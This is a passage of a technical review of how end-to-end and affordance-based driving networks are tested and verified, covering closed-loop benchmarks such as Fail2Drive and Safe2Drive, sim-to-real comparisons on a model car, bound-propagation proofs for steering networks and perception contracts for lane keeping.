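| Learning by Cheating | 100% | 94% | 51% |
| CARLA's own autopilot | 100% | 99% | 60% |

CILRS is a later version of conditional imitation learning, the end-to-end network that CAL beat in 2018. On NoCrash, CAL no longer leads in the new town. In a second table by Agarwal and colleagues, which breaks down the causes of failure, CAL is slightly ahead in regular traffic, at 28% to 22%, a much smaller gap than before. Learning by Cheating, also an end-to-end network, did much better than both. It learned from a teacher program that could read the true state of the simulator. The training method therefore seems to have mattered more than whether the output was a command or a list of affordances.

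Agarwal and colleagues also trained a controller that received its affordances directly from the simulator, so it made no perception errors. It completed 91% of the drives in dense traffic. This suggests that a short list of quantities can carry enough information for the task, and that errors in estimating them caused much of CAL's shortfall. But their simulation had no pedestrians, and their controller learned by trial and error, so perception errors cannot account for the whole difference.

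### High scores on Bench2Drive and unfamiliar scenes

Bench2Drive, now a widely used closed-loop benchmark, consists of short CARLA routes, each built around one traffic situation. Its driving score, out of 100, combines the share of each route completed with penalties for collisions and other infractions. LEAD, a recent end-to-end system with cameras, lidar and radar, scores 94.7. PDMLite, a rule-based driver that reads the true positions of everything from the simulator, scores 97.0 in a version extended for later tests.

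These scores look close to perfect, but developers train their networks on the same types of scenario that the benchmark then uses as a test. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026), in *Fail2Drive*, therefore built 100 pairs of routes averaging 219 metres. One route in each pair contains a standard CARLA scenario. The other has the same road and traffic with a single change, for example an animal crossing the street where the first has a pedestrian. Developers may not train on the changed routes. *BLUE* (2026), a later paper on driving models that use language, writes the change in a score M as

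$$100\cdot\frac{M_{gen}-M_{ID}}{M_{ID}},$$

where "gen" stands for the changed routes and "ID" (in-distribution) for the standard ones. The table applies this to the success rate.

| System | Bench2Drive driving score | Success, standard routes | Success, changed routes | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 59.9 | 39.1% | 31.4% | −19.7% |
| UniAD | 45.8 | 36.3% | 27.6% | −24.0% |
| Orion | 77.8 | 52.0% | 46.0% | −11.5% |
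| HiP-AD | 86.8 | 70.7% | 56.7% | −19.8% |
| SimLingo | 85.1 | 79.3% | 55.0% | −30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | 84.2 | 78.5% | 61.1% | −22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 (true object positions) | 92.4 | 85.0% | 58.0% | −31.8% |
| PDMLite (rule-based) | 97.0 | 97.0% | 95.3% | −1.8% |

The seven learned systems lost 22.8% of their success rate on average. PDMLite's small loss shows that a car can complete nearly all the changed routes. Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended PDMLite to handle these scenarios, however, so its result is not evidence that rules cope better with surprises.

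The scores of the four strongest learned systems fell most where the car had to do something that was rare in its training data, such as stop and wait because trucks or hay bales blocked the whole road. In one scenario, a wall stood across the road, usually with a photograph of a road printed on it, and all four systems went from near-perfect scores to zero. One of them, TransFuser++, has lidar, which measures the distance to the wall whatever is printed on it.

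PlanT 2.0 receives the true positions of objects instead of camera images. It steered around roadworks without fault, but its score dropped from 100 to 0 when the team removed the traffic cones and left only the large warning sign. The obstacle was still in its input, so the fault lay in the learned planner, which had apparently learned to use cones as the signal to change lanes. An accurate perception system would not have prevented this. In *DeepDriving* and CAL, by contrast, engineers wrote the rules that turn the networks' estimates into commands and can check those rules separately.

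The systems performed better when they only had to slow down. When the team changed the appearance of pedestrians, lead vehicles or stop signs, the combined score fell by 7.2% on average, although two of the systems often missed low, compact animals such as pigs. Gerstenecker and colleagues regard robustness in CARLA as necessary but not sufficient for robustness on the road. That is reasonable for networks trained in CARLA, but a network trained on real images could fail there simply because the graphics are unfamiliar.

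### Common hazards in Safe2Drive

The same systems also have trouble with hazards that are more common than picture walls and crocodiles. *Safe2Drive* (Sahu, Panda et al., 2026) tested LEAD and SimLingo in 75 scenarios with roadworks, 10 with pedestrians stepping into the road and 15 with people hidden behind vehicles or buildings. LEAD's driving score was 39.95, compared with 94.70 on Bench2Drive, and SimLingo's was 41.00, compared with 85.07. LEAD collided on 43% of the routes and SimLingo on 45%.

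In one scenario, a child runs across the road on a stormy night. LEAD had the child in its camera view for 1.2 seconds before the impact, but it alternated between braking and accelerating and hit the child at 21 km/h. SimLingo had the child in view for 0.65 seconds and hit the child at 36 km/h. If SimLingo held that speed throughout, the child was about 6.5 metres away when first visible. Immediate full braking on a dry road would have stopped the car after 6.2 metres. On a wet road, with a deceleration of perhaps 5 m/s², the car would still have hit the child, but at about 21 km/h. An assessor should therefore examine SimLingo's approach speed as well as its late reaction.

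The size of the drop from Bench2Drive is harder to interpret than the losses in Fail2Drive, because Sahu and colleagues did not pair their routes with easier versions or report a score for a rule-based driver. Some of the routes may be hard for any driver. Their conclusion about red-light violations also has little support. LEAD ran red lights on three of 34 routes in clear daylight and on none of 66 at dusk or at night, and three routes are too few to show that daylight is the problem. Storms had a clearer effect on SimLingo, which hit fixed objects on 48% of routes on stormy nights and on 18% on clear days. LEAD, which has lidar and radar, showed no such increase.

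Sahu and colleagues also propose a stricter score, which penalises a car for not braking before a collision, hitting roadwork objects or drifting in its lane. These penalties lower LEAD's result only from 39.95 to 36.88. Multiplying that by 0.321, the share of the drive that was smooth enough, gives the final score of 11.85. A low score therefore reflects jerky driving more than danger.

### Searching for scenarios that cause failures

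People designed the scenarios in all these benchmarks, but a search program can look for failures automatically. *Two is Better Than One* (Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues, 2023) uses such a program to test lane keeping. The program creates each road by drawing a smooth curve through a list of points. It discards roads that cross themselves or leave a 250 by 250 unit square, and the network drives on the rest. A test fails if the car leaves its lane.

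The search algorithm, MapElites, sorts roads into a grid by features such as the number of bends and their sharpness. It changes a few points of an existing road and runs the car on the result. If the car drives worse on the new road than on the one stored in the same grid cell, the new road replaces the old one. After many rounds, each cell holds a difficult road of its type. A tester can then see that the network fails on, say, roads with several sharp bends, without reading through hundreds of near-identical failures.

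Because such a search looks for bad cases on purpose, its share of failures can't be used to estimate how often the car would fail in traffic. If the search finds no failures, the network may be good or the search may have been too short. The program also varies only what the scenario description contains, so a search over road shapes will never produce a pedestrian.

### Whether simulated failures occur on a physical car

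A failure in simulation may be caused by the simulator, and a network that passes may still fail in a physical car. Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) measured both problems in *Mind the Gap!*, using a model car at one-sixteenth scale. They built a simulated copy of the car and its 11-metre track, matching details such as the camera's height and field of view. They trained three lane-keeping networks for each car, simulated and physical, including NVIDIA's DAVE-2, the early PilotNet design. All six networks completed 50 laps without leaving the track.

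Under these normal conditions, steering angles did not differ significantly between the two settings, but the car's position on the track did, so comparing steering angles alone would have missed the difference. The physical car drove less smoothly. Stocco and colleagues suggest that this may be due to noisier images and to a delay between a command and the movement of the wheels that their simulator lacked.

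They then disturbed the camera images while the car was driving. In 285 tests they used ordinary corruptions such as blur, noise and fog. In another 36 they added an adversarial pattern calculated to push the steering to one side. They rated the severity of each drive from 0 for a clean lap to 15 for leaving the track for good in the first section.

| Disturbance | Same severity | Worse in simulation | Worse on the physical car |
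|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corruptions (285 tests) | 165 (58%) | 44 (15%) | 76 (27%) |
| Adversarial patterns (36 tests) | 20 (56%) | 16 (44%) | 0 |

Identical severity is a strict criterion, because a car that leaves the track one section later counts as a mismatch. For a safety assessment, the share of tests passed in simulation but failed on the physical car matters more. The networks passed 86 tests in simulation and failed 25 of these (29%) on the physical car. In 21 of the 25 failures, the car left the track and did not recover.

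Stocco and colleagues conclude that testers can study adversarial patterns in simulation alone, since none did more harm on the physical car than in simulation. Thirty-six tests with one method of attack are weak evidence for this conclusion. Simulation also exaggerated the danger. The Chauffeur network failed eight of its twelve adversarial tests in simulation and none on the track.

The paper describes a way to choose which of the tests passed in simulation to repeat on the physical car. The method runs the network several times on each image with random parts switched off and measures how much the steering varies. Repeating only the tests with above-median variation would have avoided 44 of the 86 physical runs and still caught 21 of the 25 failures. The paper reports the loss as 5%, which is the four missed failures out of about 86 tests. In all four, the car left the track for good.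 There were 21 failures of this kind, the most serious, so the method missed 19% of them.

These figures come from a small car driving at up to 5 km/h on one track without traffic, so they cannot be applied directly to a full-size vehicle. The networks for the two settings had the same design but were trained on different images, so some of the disagreement may come from the training rather than the simulator.

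Few testers have an exact copy of their car in software. Biagiola and colleagues tested whether two general-purpose simulators, which they call digital siblings, could replace one. Their program generates difficult roads in each simulator, runs them in the other and reports a failure only if it occurs in both. The pair predicted failures better than either simulator alone. However, the reference for this comparison was a simulated copy of the same kind of model car, and Stocco and colleagues had already shown how far such a copy can differ from the physical car. Requiring agreement reduces false alarms but also discards any failure that only one simulator reproduces, so a cautious tester would check those failures on a track.

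### Learned world simulators

Programmers built CARLA's streets and traffic. In a learned world simulator, a neural network trained on recordings instead generates the next sensor images from the previous ones and the car's actions. The Waymo World Model and NVIDIA's OmniDreams, both from 2026, are examples. Such simulators may produce realistic images of events that test drivers would struggle to stage.

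Waymo argues, in support of its own method, that replaying recorded data is not enough. It says the other vehicles in its closed-loop simulation react naturally to its car, so the company can find rare dangers before the car meets them on the road. The criticism of replayed data agrees with the independent results on recorded tests, but Waymo's argument includes no figures on how often a failure in its simulator also occurs on the road, or how often its simulated drivers react as real ones do.

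Guan and colleagues warn that a learned simulator can look convincing and still miss rare interactions or the effects of the car's own actions. They ask for separate checks of the images and of other road users' reactions. The problem resembles compounding error. When the tested car does something unusual, the simulator has to predict what happens next in a situation its recordings may not contain, and it bases each later image on that prediction. It has the least training data for dangerous situations, where testers most need its predictions to be accurate.

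Nobody can watch the tens of billions of miles that Waymo says it simulates, so the company uses another AI system, the Waymo Critic, to find unsafe, illegal or uncomfortable driving. Waymo says that without a good critic the driving software would risk "grading its own homework." The critic can also make mistakes. To estimate how many dangerous drives it misses, human reviewers would have to check a sample of the drives it passed as well as those it flagged.

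## Mathematical proofs about end-to-end steering networks

However many miles a simulator runs, its tests cover only the inputs that occurred in them. Fog can have any density, so a network that steers well in clear air and in dense fog may still fail somewhere in between. A proof can cover all the densities at once. It starts from a set X of images and establishes that

$$|f(x) - f(x_0)| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } x \in X,$$

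where f(x) is the network's steering on image x, x₀ is the clear image and δ is the largest acceptable change. This is verification. Whether X contains the images that real fog produces, and whether δ keeps the car in its lane, are questions of validation, and the proof can't answer them.

### Bound propagation on a toy network

The usual method is bound propagation, which pushes a whole range of inputs through the network's layers and computes a range that the output cannot leave. Take a network with one input s, the strength of the fog from 0 (clear) to 1 (full), and two hidden units. Each is a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which passes on positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output is the change in steering, in degrees:

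$$y = \text{ReLU}(s) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(s - 0.5).$$

As the fog thickens, y rises from 0 to 0.5 degrees at s = 0.5 and falls back to 0 at s = 1, so tests in clear air and in full fog would show no change.

The simplest form of bound propagation computes a range for each unit separately. The first unit lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.5, so y lies between 0 − 2 × 0.5 = −1 and 1 − 0 = 1. This range is four times as wide as the true one. For y to reach 1, the first unit would have to be 1, which requires s = 1, and the second would have to be 0, which requires s ≤ 0.5. The calculation includes impossible combinations like this one along with all the possible ones, so its range can be too wide but never too narrow.

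A more precise method, CROWN, encloses each ReLU between two straight lines and expresses the bounds in terms of the original input. Here the second unit lies between 0 and 0.5s, so y is at least s − 2 × 0.5s = 0 and at most s ≤ 1. Splitting the range of s in half makes the bounds exact, because y = s in the lower half and y = 1 − s in the upper half, and both stay between 0 and 0.5.

If the limit is 0.6 degrees, CROWN can prove the network safe only with the cut. If the limit is 0.4 degrees, no amount of cutting will produce a proof, because the network exceeds the limit. A failed proof can therefore mean that the network is unsafe or that the calculated bounds are too loose. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes "complete" verifiers, which keep splitting the problem until they find either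 a proof or a counterexample. Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so in the worst case the time needed can grow exponentially with network size.

### Choosing a realistic set of disturbances

Most verification research uses a simpler set of images than those fog can produce. The set contains every version of one image in which each pixel changes independently by up to a small amount, often one or two of the 255 brightness steps. A person would not notice such changes, and fog or darkness changes many pixels far more.

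Allowing larger changes doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a lane marking has a brightness of 0.7 and the road around it 0.3. If every pixel may change by 0.2, the allowed set includes an image in which both are 0.5 and the marking has vanished. No network could find the lane in that image, so the proof fails however well the network steers at night. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) make the same objection in *Testing Between the Test Cases*: a set of pixel changes large enough to include a night image also includes images no camera could form.

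Some verification benchmarks use disturbances that are more physical. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes one that moves an indoor camera by only about a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. Another puts an image generator in front of the network under test. The generator draws a car at a chosen distance and uses four other numbers to control the surroundings, so the verifier handles five inputs instead of thousands of pixels. However, the proof covers only images that the generator can draw.

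Ghalan and colleagues used blends of two rendered images. At each position p along a road in the CARLA simulator, they rendered one clear image and one with full fog, night or low sun from exactly the same camera position. The set consists of all the blends between them:

$$x_p(s) = x_p^{\text{clear}} + s\,(x_p^{\text{cond}} - x_p^{\text{clear}}), \qquad 0 \le s \le 1.$$

They had tried three other approaches first. A standard formula for fog reproduced CARLA's fog images fairly well, but the network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to the simulator's. Real photographs of the same places in good and bad weather came from separate drives, so the viewpoint and the scenery differed too. They gave up on rain because CARLA's rain varies randomly over time, which a blend of two images cannot represent.

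### From lane width to a steering tolerance

Ghalan and colleagues simulated a Tesla Model 3 driving at a constant 20 mph (8.94 m/s) on a highway and on an arterial road with tighter bends. For each road, they trained one network on clear images only and another on clear, fog, night and low-sun images. The four networks each learned from a larger PilotNet-type teacher network and contain between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLU units.

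The lane is 3.5 metres wide and the car 2.164, so a centred car has (3.5 − 2.164)/2 = 0.668 metres to spare on each side. To turn this distance into a steering limit, Ghalan and colleagues assume a constant steering error Δδ. The car's heading then drifts at a rate of vΔδ/L, where v is the speed and L the wheelbase of 3.005 metres. The sideways speed grows along with the heading error, and after T seconds the car is off its line by

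$$d(T) = \frac{v^2T^2}{2L}\,\Delta\delta.$$

T stands for how long an error lasts before the car either corrects it or leaves the lane because of it. They set T to 1.85 seconds, based on the steering bias at which laps on the highway began to fail, and reused the value on the arterial road. Setting d to 0.668 metres gives

$$\Delta\delta = \frac{2 \times 3.005 \times 0.668}{8.94^2 \times 1.85^2} \approx 0.0147\ \text{radians},$$

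or 0.84 degrees. The networks express steering as a fraction of 70 degrees, so the tolerance is 0.84/70 = 0.0120. It shrinks with the square of the speed. At 60 mph, with the same T, it would be less than a tenth of a degree, so the highway results don't carry over to normal highway speeds.

On the arterial road, the verifier examined 133 positions, about 14 metres apart. At each one it cut the range of s into 16 pieces, used CROWN to bound how far the steering could move from its value on the clear image, and kept the worst result. With only four pieces, the bound for one case came out at 1.07 times the tolerance, so the number of pieces can decide a verdict. A network receives a certificate if

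$$\max_{s_1,\dots,s_{133}} \left|\frac{1}{133}\sum_{p=1}^{133}\Delta_p(s_p)\right| \le 0.0120,$$

where Δ_p(s_p) is the change in steering at position p. Ghalan and colleagues had first used the single worst position instead of the average, but this rejected networks that drove without trouble.

Each position can have its own strength, so ten strengths at each of 133 positions make 10¹³³ combinations. Each position contributes separately to the average, so the worst combination consists of the worst strength at each position, and a tester could find it by running the network on 1,330 images. Ghalan and colleagues therefore overstate what the proof achieves when they point out that nobody could drive or sample all the combinations. The proof adds certainty about the strengths between the ten tested ones.

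### Verdicts compared with driven laps

Ghalan and colleagues also drove three laps with each condition at full strength. The table omits clear weather, where the change in steering is zero by definition.

| Road | Network trained on | Condition | Laps | Furthest from lane centre | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | Clear only | Fog | passed | 0.40 m | yes |
| Highway | Clear only | Night | failed | left lane | no |
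| Highway | Clear only | Low sun | failed | left lane | no |
| Highway | All four | Fog | passed | 0.11 m | yes |
| Highway | All four | Night | passed | 0.26 m | yes |
| Highway | All four | Low sun | passed | 0.16 m | yes |
| Arterial | Clear only | Fog | failed | left lane | no |
| Arterial | Clear only | Night | failed | left lane | no |
| Arterial | Clear only | Low sun | failed | left lane | no |
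| Arterial | All four | Fog | passed | 0.59 m | no |
| Arterial | All four | Night | passed | 0.30 m | no |
| Arterial | All four | Low sun | passed | 0.67 m | yes |

The certificates match the laps in ten of the twelve cases. The six matches on the highway are weaker evidence than they look because the team fitted T to laps on that road. However, the highway verdicts stay the same over a 1.7-fold range of T, which corresponds to an almost threefold range in the tolerance.

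The main finding is that the clear-trained network on the arterial road would have passed a check at full fog alone, even though it exceeded the tolerance in lighter fog. Its average change in steering was 0.69 of the tolerance in full fog but 1.01 at a strength of 0.41. Low sun gave a clearer result, with 0.37 at full strength and 1.87 at a strength of 0.60. Shortening T by a hundredth of a second would bring the fog figure down to 1.00, but T would have to fall to about 1.35 seconds to do the same for the low-sun figure.

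Both mismatches involve the mixed-trained network on the arterial road, one in fog and one at night. The network's average stays within the tolerance at any single strength applied to the whole road, which fits the clean laps. But the proof also covers strengths that vary from one position to the next, and some combinations raise the average to 1.18 times the tolerance in fog and 1.21 times at night. These averages come from the network's actual outputs on blended images, so a more precise calculation would not bring them within the tolerance.

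Whether these refusals are useful depends on the disturbance. Fog forms patches, and a car at night passes in and out of street lighting, but the worst combination may switch between clear and full strength every 14 metres. Limiting how fast the strength can change along the road would make the result more relevant.

A certificate was also a poor indicator of how much room the car had left. On the arterial road with the mixed-trained network, the car used its entire 0.67-metre margin in low sun, a condition with a certificate, but strayed at most 0.30 metres at night, a condition without one.

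### Whether intermediate strengths explain the failures

The clear-trained network left its lane on the arterial road in fog and low sun. Ghalan and colleagues attribute this to the intermediate strengths, but that doesn't follow, because the laps took place at full strength, where the average was within the tolerance. The same network also failed on the highway in low sun, although its average stayed within the tolerance at every strength.

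So in three of the five failed cases, the test would have predicted a pass for the condition the car actually drove in. It was correct to deny these networks certificates, but only because the proof covered a wider set of disturbances than the laps did. The predicted failure in fog of strength 0.41 is also untested, because Ghalan and colleagues left laps at intermediate fog strengths for later work.

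Averaging over the lap may be one reason for these missed failures. By the study's formula, an error equal to the tolerance uses up the whole margin in 1.85 seconds. The car covers about 16.5 metres in that time and passes only one or two of the 133 positions. If the steering were off by three times the tolerance at two neighbouring positions and correct everywhere else, the car would move about two metres sideways, but the average error would be only 6/133 of the tolerance, or less than 5%. About three quarters of the arterial road is straight and its tightest bends have a radius of 22 to 27 metres, so an error confined to the bends could easily have little effect on the average. Averaging over each 1.85-second stretch would fit the derivation better, but would need more closely spaced positions.

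The tolerance also assumes that the car starts in the centre of its lane. In clear weather on the arterial road, the clear-trained network strayed up to 0.42 metres from the centre, which left 0.25 of the 0.668 metres. As in the tests with altered images, a network that did not use its camera images would pass perfectly. Ghalan and colleagues therefore rely on the clear-weather laps to show that a network can steer at all.

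A blend may also differ from real light fog. In the standard formula, contrast falls exponentially with distance. Suppose full fog leaves 37% of the contrast at 20 metres and less than 1% at 100 metres. A blend of strength 0.41 leaves 74% at 20 metres and 59% at 100 metres, whereas real fog that left 74% at 20 metres would leave only 22% at 100 metres. The blend therefore shows distant parts of the road that light fog would obscure, and the effect on the steering depends on how far ahead the network looks. A half-strength night image has a similar problem because it combines headlight beams with daylight and the sun's shadows. Ghalan and colleagues could check this by rendering several fog densities in CARLA and comparing the steering on those images and on the blends, but they report no such comparison.

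Finally, a proof applies to only one set of weights. Ghalan and colleagues trained 16 more mixed-condition networks for the arterial road and tested them over 83 laps against a stricter limit than before. None passed, so the network in the table may not be typical.

### How large a network verifiers can handle

Ghalan and colleagues kept their networks small because bound propagation takes more computation in larger networks. They also kept them shallow because, with the same number of units, deeper networks had bounds 2.3 to 3.7 times as wide. Each case took only a few minutes on one graphics processor, about as long as driving it in simulation.

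Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, found that the best tools in this annual competition were converging on one approach, which combines bound propagation on graphics processors with repeated splitting. α,β-CROWN, the winner in both 2025 and 2026, works this way.

The largest network in the 2026 competition, an image classifier called VGG-16, has 138 million weights. Its inclusion doesn't show that verifiers can prove useful properties of networks that size, because a benchmark can include problems that no tool solves, and some of the VGG-16 problems change only one pixel. Ladner and colleagues give more informative figures for seven-layer networks that classify tiny photographs. Developers had trained these networks to make proofs easier, and each pixel could change by at most two brightness steps.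 With a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem, α,β-CROWN still ran out of time on 14% of the problems for one network. That network classified 85% of unaltered images correctly, but the verifier could prove the result stable for only 60%.

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, are even harder to verify. The competition's two image transformers have only two or three layers and about 70,000 weights each, because the benchmark's organisers shrank them to make proofs feasible. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports bounds for transformers of up to 265,000 weights, roughly the size of PilotNet in 2016, at about 54 seconds per example. The driving systems that Guan and colleagues survey now include large transformers and models that combine vision with language. Even a small language model has hundreds of millions of weights, about a thousand times as many as the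 largest of these verified transformers.

A disturbance with one adjustable number, like the blend, is much easier to handle than independent changes to thousands of pixels, so it may allow proofs about larger networks than the pixel benchmarks suggest. Memory would still be a limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 units needs about 4 gigabytes for its weights alone. They cut peak memory by 34 to 39% by splitting the weights between two graphics processors, which left the bounds unchanged. Splitting the calculation as well halved the memory but made the bounds much looser in deeper networks.

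Verifiers also contain errors. In 2025 the second-placed tool, NeuralSAT, solved 2,437 problems but gave five answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Kaulen and colleagues found that some counterexamples violated the requirement on one computer but not on another, because the machines rounded numbers differently. Most proofs assume exact arithmetic, so for a network very close to its limit, an assessor would also have to check how the car's processor rounds.

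## Error limits and proofs for affordance-based perception

Large networks are hard to verify, but part of the safety argument for an affordance-based system can be made without analyzing the network. Engineers can start from a requirement on the car, such as stopping before an obstacle, and work backwards to the largest error they can allow in each affordance estimate. They then have to check whether the network stays within those limits. A network that maps images directly to a steering angle has no intermediate affordance estimates to which such limits could apply.

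According to *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019), requirements of this kind should list the facts the car has to perceive and give each driving scenario a detection range, with limits on uncertainty and timing.

### From stopping distance to error limit

Suppose a car approaches a stationary car at v = 20 m/s (72 km/h) and can brake at a = 6 m/s². It needs v²/2a = 400/12 = 33.3 metres to stop. Assume also that the brakes take T = 0.3 seconds to act after the camera records an image, that the network delivers f = 10 estimates a second, and that the car should stop g = 4 metres short of the obstacle. If the controller brakes once the estimated distance falls to R, and the network may overestimate the distance by up to e, the car stops in time provided that

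$$R \ge \frac{v^2}{2a} + v\left(T + \frac{1}{f}\right) + g + e.$$

Without the error, the right-hand side is 33.3 + 8 + 4 = 45.3 metres. R cannot exceed the distance at which the network reliably detects a car, so a network with a range shorter than 45.3 metres fails the requirement however accurate it is. With a range of 50 metres, it may overestimate the distance by at most 4.7 metres. Underestimates make the car brake unnecessarily, so they need a separate limit.

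*DeepDriving* drove at the same speed, and Chen and colleagues reported that its estimates were reliable to about 30 metres. If it first noticed a stationary car at that distance, it would hit the car at about 38 km/h under the assumptions above. Even with perfect estimates within 30 metres, the formula allows a speed of only about 55 km/h. The network's mean error of 4.7 metres for the car ahead happens to equal the whole allowance for a range of 50 metres. If its errors followed a bell curve centred on zero, about one estimate in five would be more than 4.7 metres too long. The drives did not expose the problem because traffic in the game kept moving.

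The required range grows quickly with speed. At 30 m/s it is 91 metres before any allowance for error, and at 20 m/s on a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², it is 62 metres. A car therefore has to slow down when its brakes or sensors get worse. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, experts working on UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, discussed forward detection ranges and ways to adapt speed when braking performance or detection range is impaired.

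A limit can also apply to how long an error lasts. *The missing link* (2021), a paper on safety cases for perception, considers a car braking comfortably for a stopped vehicle, with the same 4-metre target gap. If the network briefly fails to detect the vehicle, the car stops braking and has to brake harder afterwards. A collision becomes unavoidable once the remaining distance is shorter than v²/2a, where v is the car's speed and a is its maximum deceleration. In the paper's example, with ten images a second, this happens after five consecutive misses, so a tester should look for runs of that length and can worry less about single misses.

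*MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) estimates how often a perception error coincides with a dangerous situation, using recordings of German highway traffic and perception data from the company Lyft. It concludes that only 19.9% of severe perception errors can lead to vehicle failures, so the allowable rate of such errors is about five times the allowable rate of vehicle failures. The calculation assumes that the perception system is equally likely to miss an object at any speed, which the paper concedes may not hold because a faster car has to detect objects further away.

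### Perception contracts for lane keeping

The braking example involves one estimate and one decision. In lane keeping, the controller uses two estimates at once, and each decision changes the position from which the car takes the next image. Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, dealt with this by means of what later papers call a perception contract. For every true state x of the car, the contract gives a set M(x) of acceptable estimates. It has to meet two conditions:

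$$\text{conformance:}\quad h(x,e) \in M(x) \quad\text{for all } x \in R,\ e \in E,$$

$$\text{correctness:}\quad f(x, g(z)) \in R \quad\text{for all } x \in R,\ z \in M(x).$$

Here h(x, e) is the network's estimate in state x and environment e (such as the light and the type of road), g is the controller, f gives the car's next state, and R is a set of safe states. Correctness means that the controller keeps the car inside R as long as the estimates it receives are acceptable. Only conformance depends on the network, so engineers can prove correctness from the controller's code and a model of how the car moves.

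Hsieh and colleagues simulated a small electric vehicle driving at a speed v of 2.8 m/s (10 km/h) on a straight road with lanes 4 metres wide. The LaneNet network marked the lane lines in each camera image, and a program used them to calculate two affordances, the car's offset d from the lane centre and the angle ψ between car and lane. The controller used the steering rule from Conditional Affordance Learning without its damping term, δ = ψ + arctan(Kd/v), with K = 0.45 and the steering angle δ capped at 35 degrees.

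The simplest version of the proof requires that the car's distance from the lane centre never grows. A car that starts within 1.2 metres of the centre then cannot reach the boundary at 2 metres. In the model, the car moves towards the centre as long as δ exceeds the true ψ. If the network gets the offset right but the angle wrong by ε, then δ − ψ = ε + arctan(Kd/v). A car one metre off centre therefore tolerates an angle error of up to arctan(0.45/2.8), or 9.1 degrees, in the harmful direction. The tolerance falls to 1.8 degrees at 20 centimetres and to zero at the centre.

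Real estimates have errors in both quantities, and the errors depend on where the car is. Hsieh and colleagues therefore divided the states within 1.2 metres and 15 degrees of the lane centre into cells, for instance 80 cells of 0.3 metres by 3 degrees. They collected at least 300 simulated images per cell and fitted a linear formula that predicts the network's typical estimate from the true values, including any systematic bias. An optimisation program then found the largest circle around this typical estimate that contains no estimate leading to a violation. These circles form the contract. Finally, they replaced the network with the contract in the controller's C code and used CBMC, a tool that searches programs for possible violations, to confirm that none existed.

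The last step was to run the network on new images and measure the share of estimates that fell inside the circles. With the finest division, into 160 cells, the share exceeded 90% in several cells. It was higher when the test images came only from two-lane roads than when they included four-lane and six-lane roads, because the network's estimates varied less. Hardly any estimates fell inside the circles around the lane centre, because the tolerance there shrinks towards zero.

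Hsieh and colleagues regard the failure at the centre as unimportant because a car there is already where it should be. Their vehicle's speed supports this view. The car travels 28 centimetres in each step of a tenth of a second, so even the worst possible single estimate moves a centred car that points along the lane only about 16 centimetres sideways. A complete proof would also have to show that the car recovers after several bad estimates in a row.

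Their main version has a further gap. It requires that the combined quantity |ψ + arctan(Kd/v)|, rather than the distance from the centre, never grows. This quantity is also zero for a car that is a metre off centre and heading back at 9 degrees, so the contract breaks down there too, well away from the safe middle of the lane. A smaller value also does not guarantee a safer position. A car 1.2 metres off centre and pointing 15 degrees outwards has a value of 25.9 degrees, while a car 2.1 metres off centre, already outside its lane, has a value of only 18.6 degrees if it points straight along the road. Proving that the car stays in its lane therefore takes an additional argument, which the version based on distance alone does not need.

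### Proved correctness and sampled conformance

The correctness proof shows that, within the model of the car, no sequence of acceptable estimates can break the requirement, including sequences that nobody has tested. Conformance is the percentage of estimates that are acceptable, measured on sample images. At 90% conformance and ten estimates a second, the car gets an unacceptable estimate about once a second. Most of these may do no harm, because the contract is stricter than safety requires, but the proof doesn't apply to a drive that includes them.

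Samples can't establish perfect conformance either. If 300 random images from a cell all conformed, the true rate of violations could still be as high as 1% at the usual 95% confidence, or one violation every ten seconds. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 images without a violation. These limits hold only if the test images resemble those the car will record in use. Hsieh and colleagues sampled positions and environments uniformly, and they warn against reading the measured share as the probability that the car is safe.

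*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to measure how well a safety guarantee holds in a new environment. It describes the network's errors with ranges of probabilities instead of a fixed limit. For example, engineers might estimate from data that the network places the car too far left in 2 to 5% of images. A verification program uses the worst values in all such ranges to calculate a minimum probability, 1 − β, that the system stays safe. The engineers then collect images in the new environment and calculate the probability, 1 − γ, that the true error rates there lie within the original ranges.

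If the network now makes the error in 9 of 200 images, the observed rate of 4.5% is within the range of 2 to 5%, but the true rate could easily be higher. If all rates are treated as equally likely beforehand, the probability that the true rate is in this range is only a little over one half. The guarantee is then "with a confidence of about 50%, the system is safe with a probability of at least 1 − β", which is weak but accurately reflects the evidence. Peper and colleagues tested the method on a synthetic task and on a standard toy problem in which a cart must gain enough momentum to climb a hill, so its value for road vehicles is still an open question.

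### Using a contract to correct estimates

Hsieh and colleagues used their contract before driving, when a simulator supplies the car's true state. On the road the car has only the estimate, so Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, use the contract in reverse. Their program works out which true states could have produced a given estimate, picks the riskiest, and has the controller act as if that state were the real one. If the network estimates in fog that the car ahead is 30 metres away, and the true distance could be anything from 24 to 33 metres, the controller brakes as it would at 24.

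To learn which true states are possible for a given estimate, Miao and colleagues collected 5,000 pairs of true states and estimates in CARLA, under 20 kinds of weather, and used them to train a Bayesian neural network. The network's weights are random, so running it repeatedly on the same estimate gives a spread of possible true states. They tested adaptive cruise control with lane keeping in 54 scenarios, combining three road shapes, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers.

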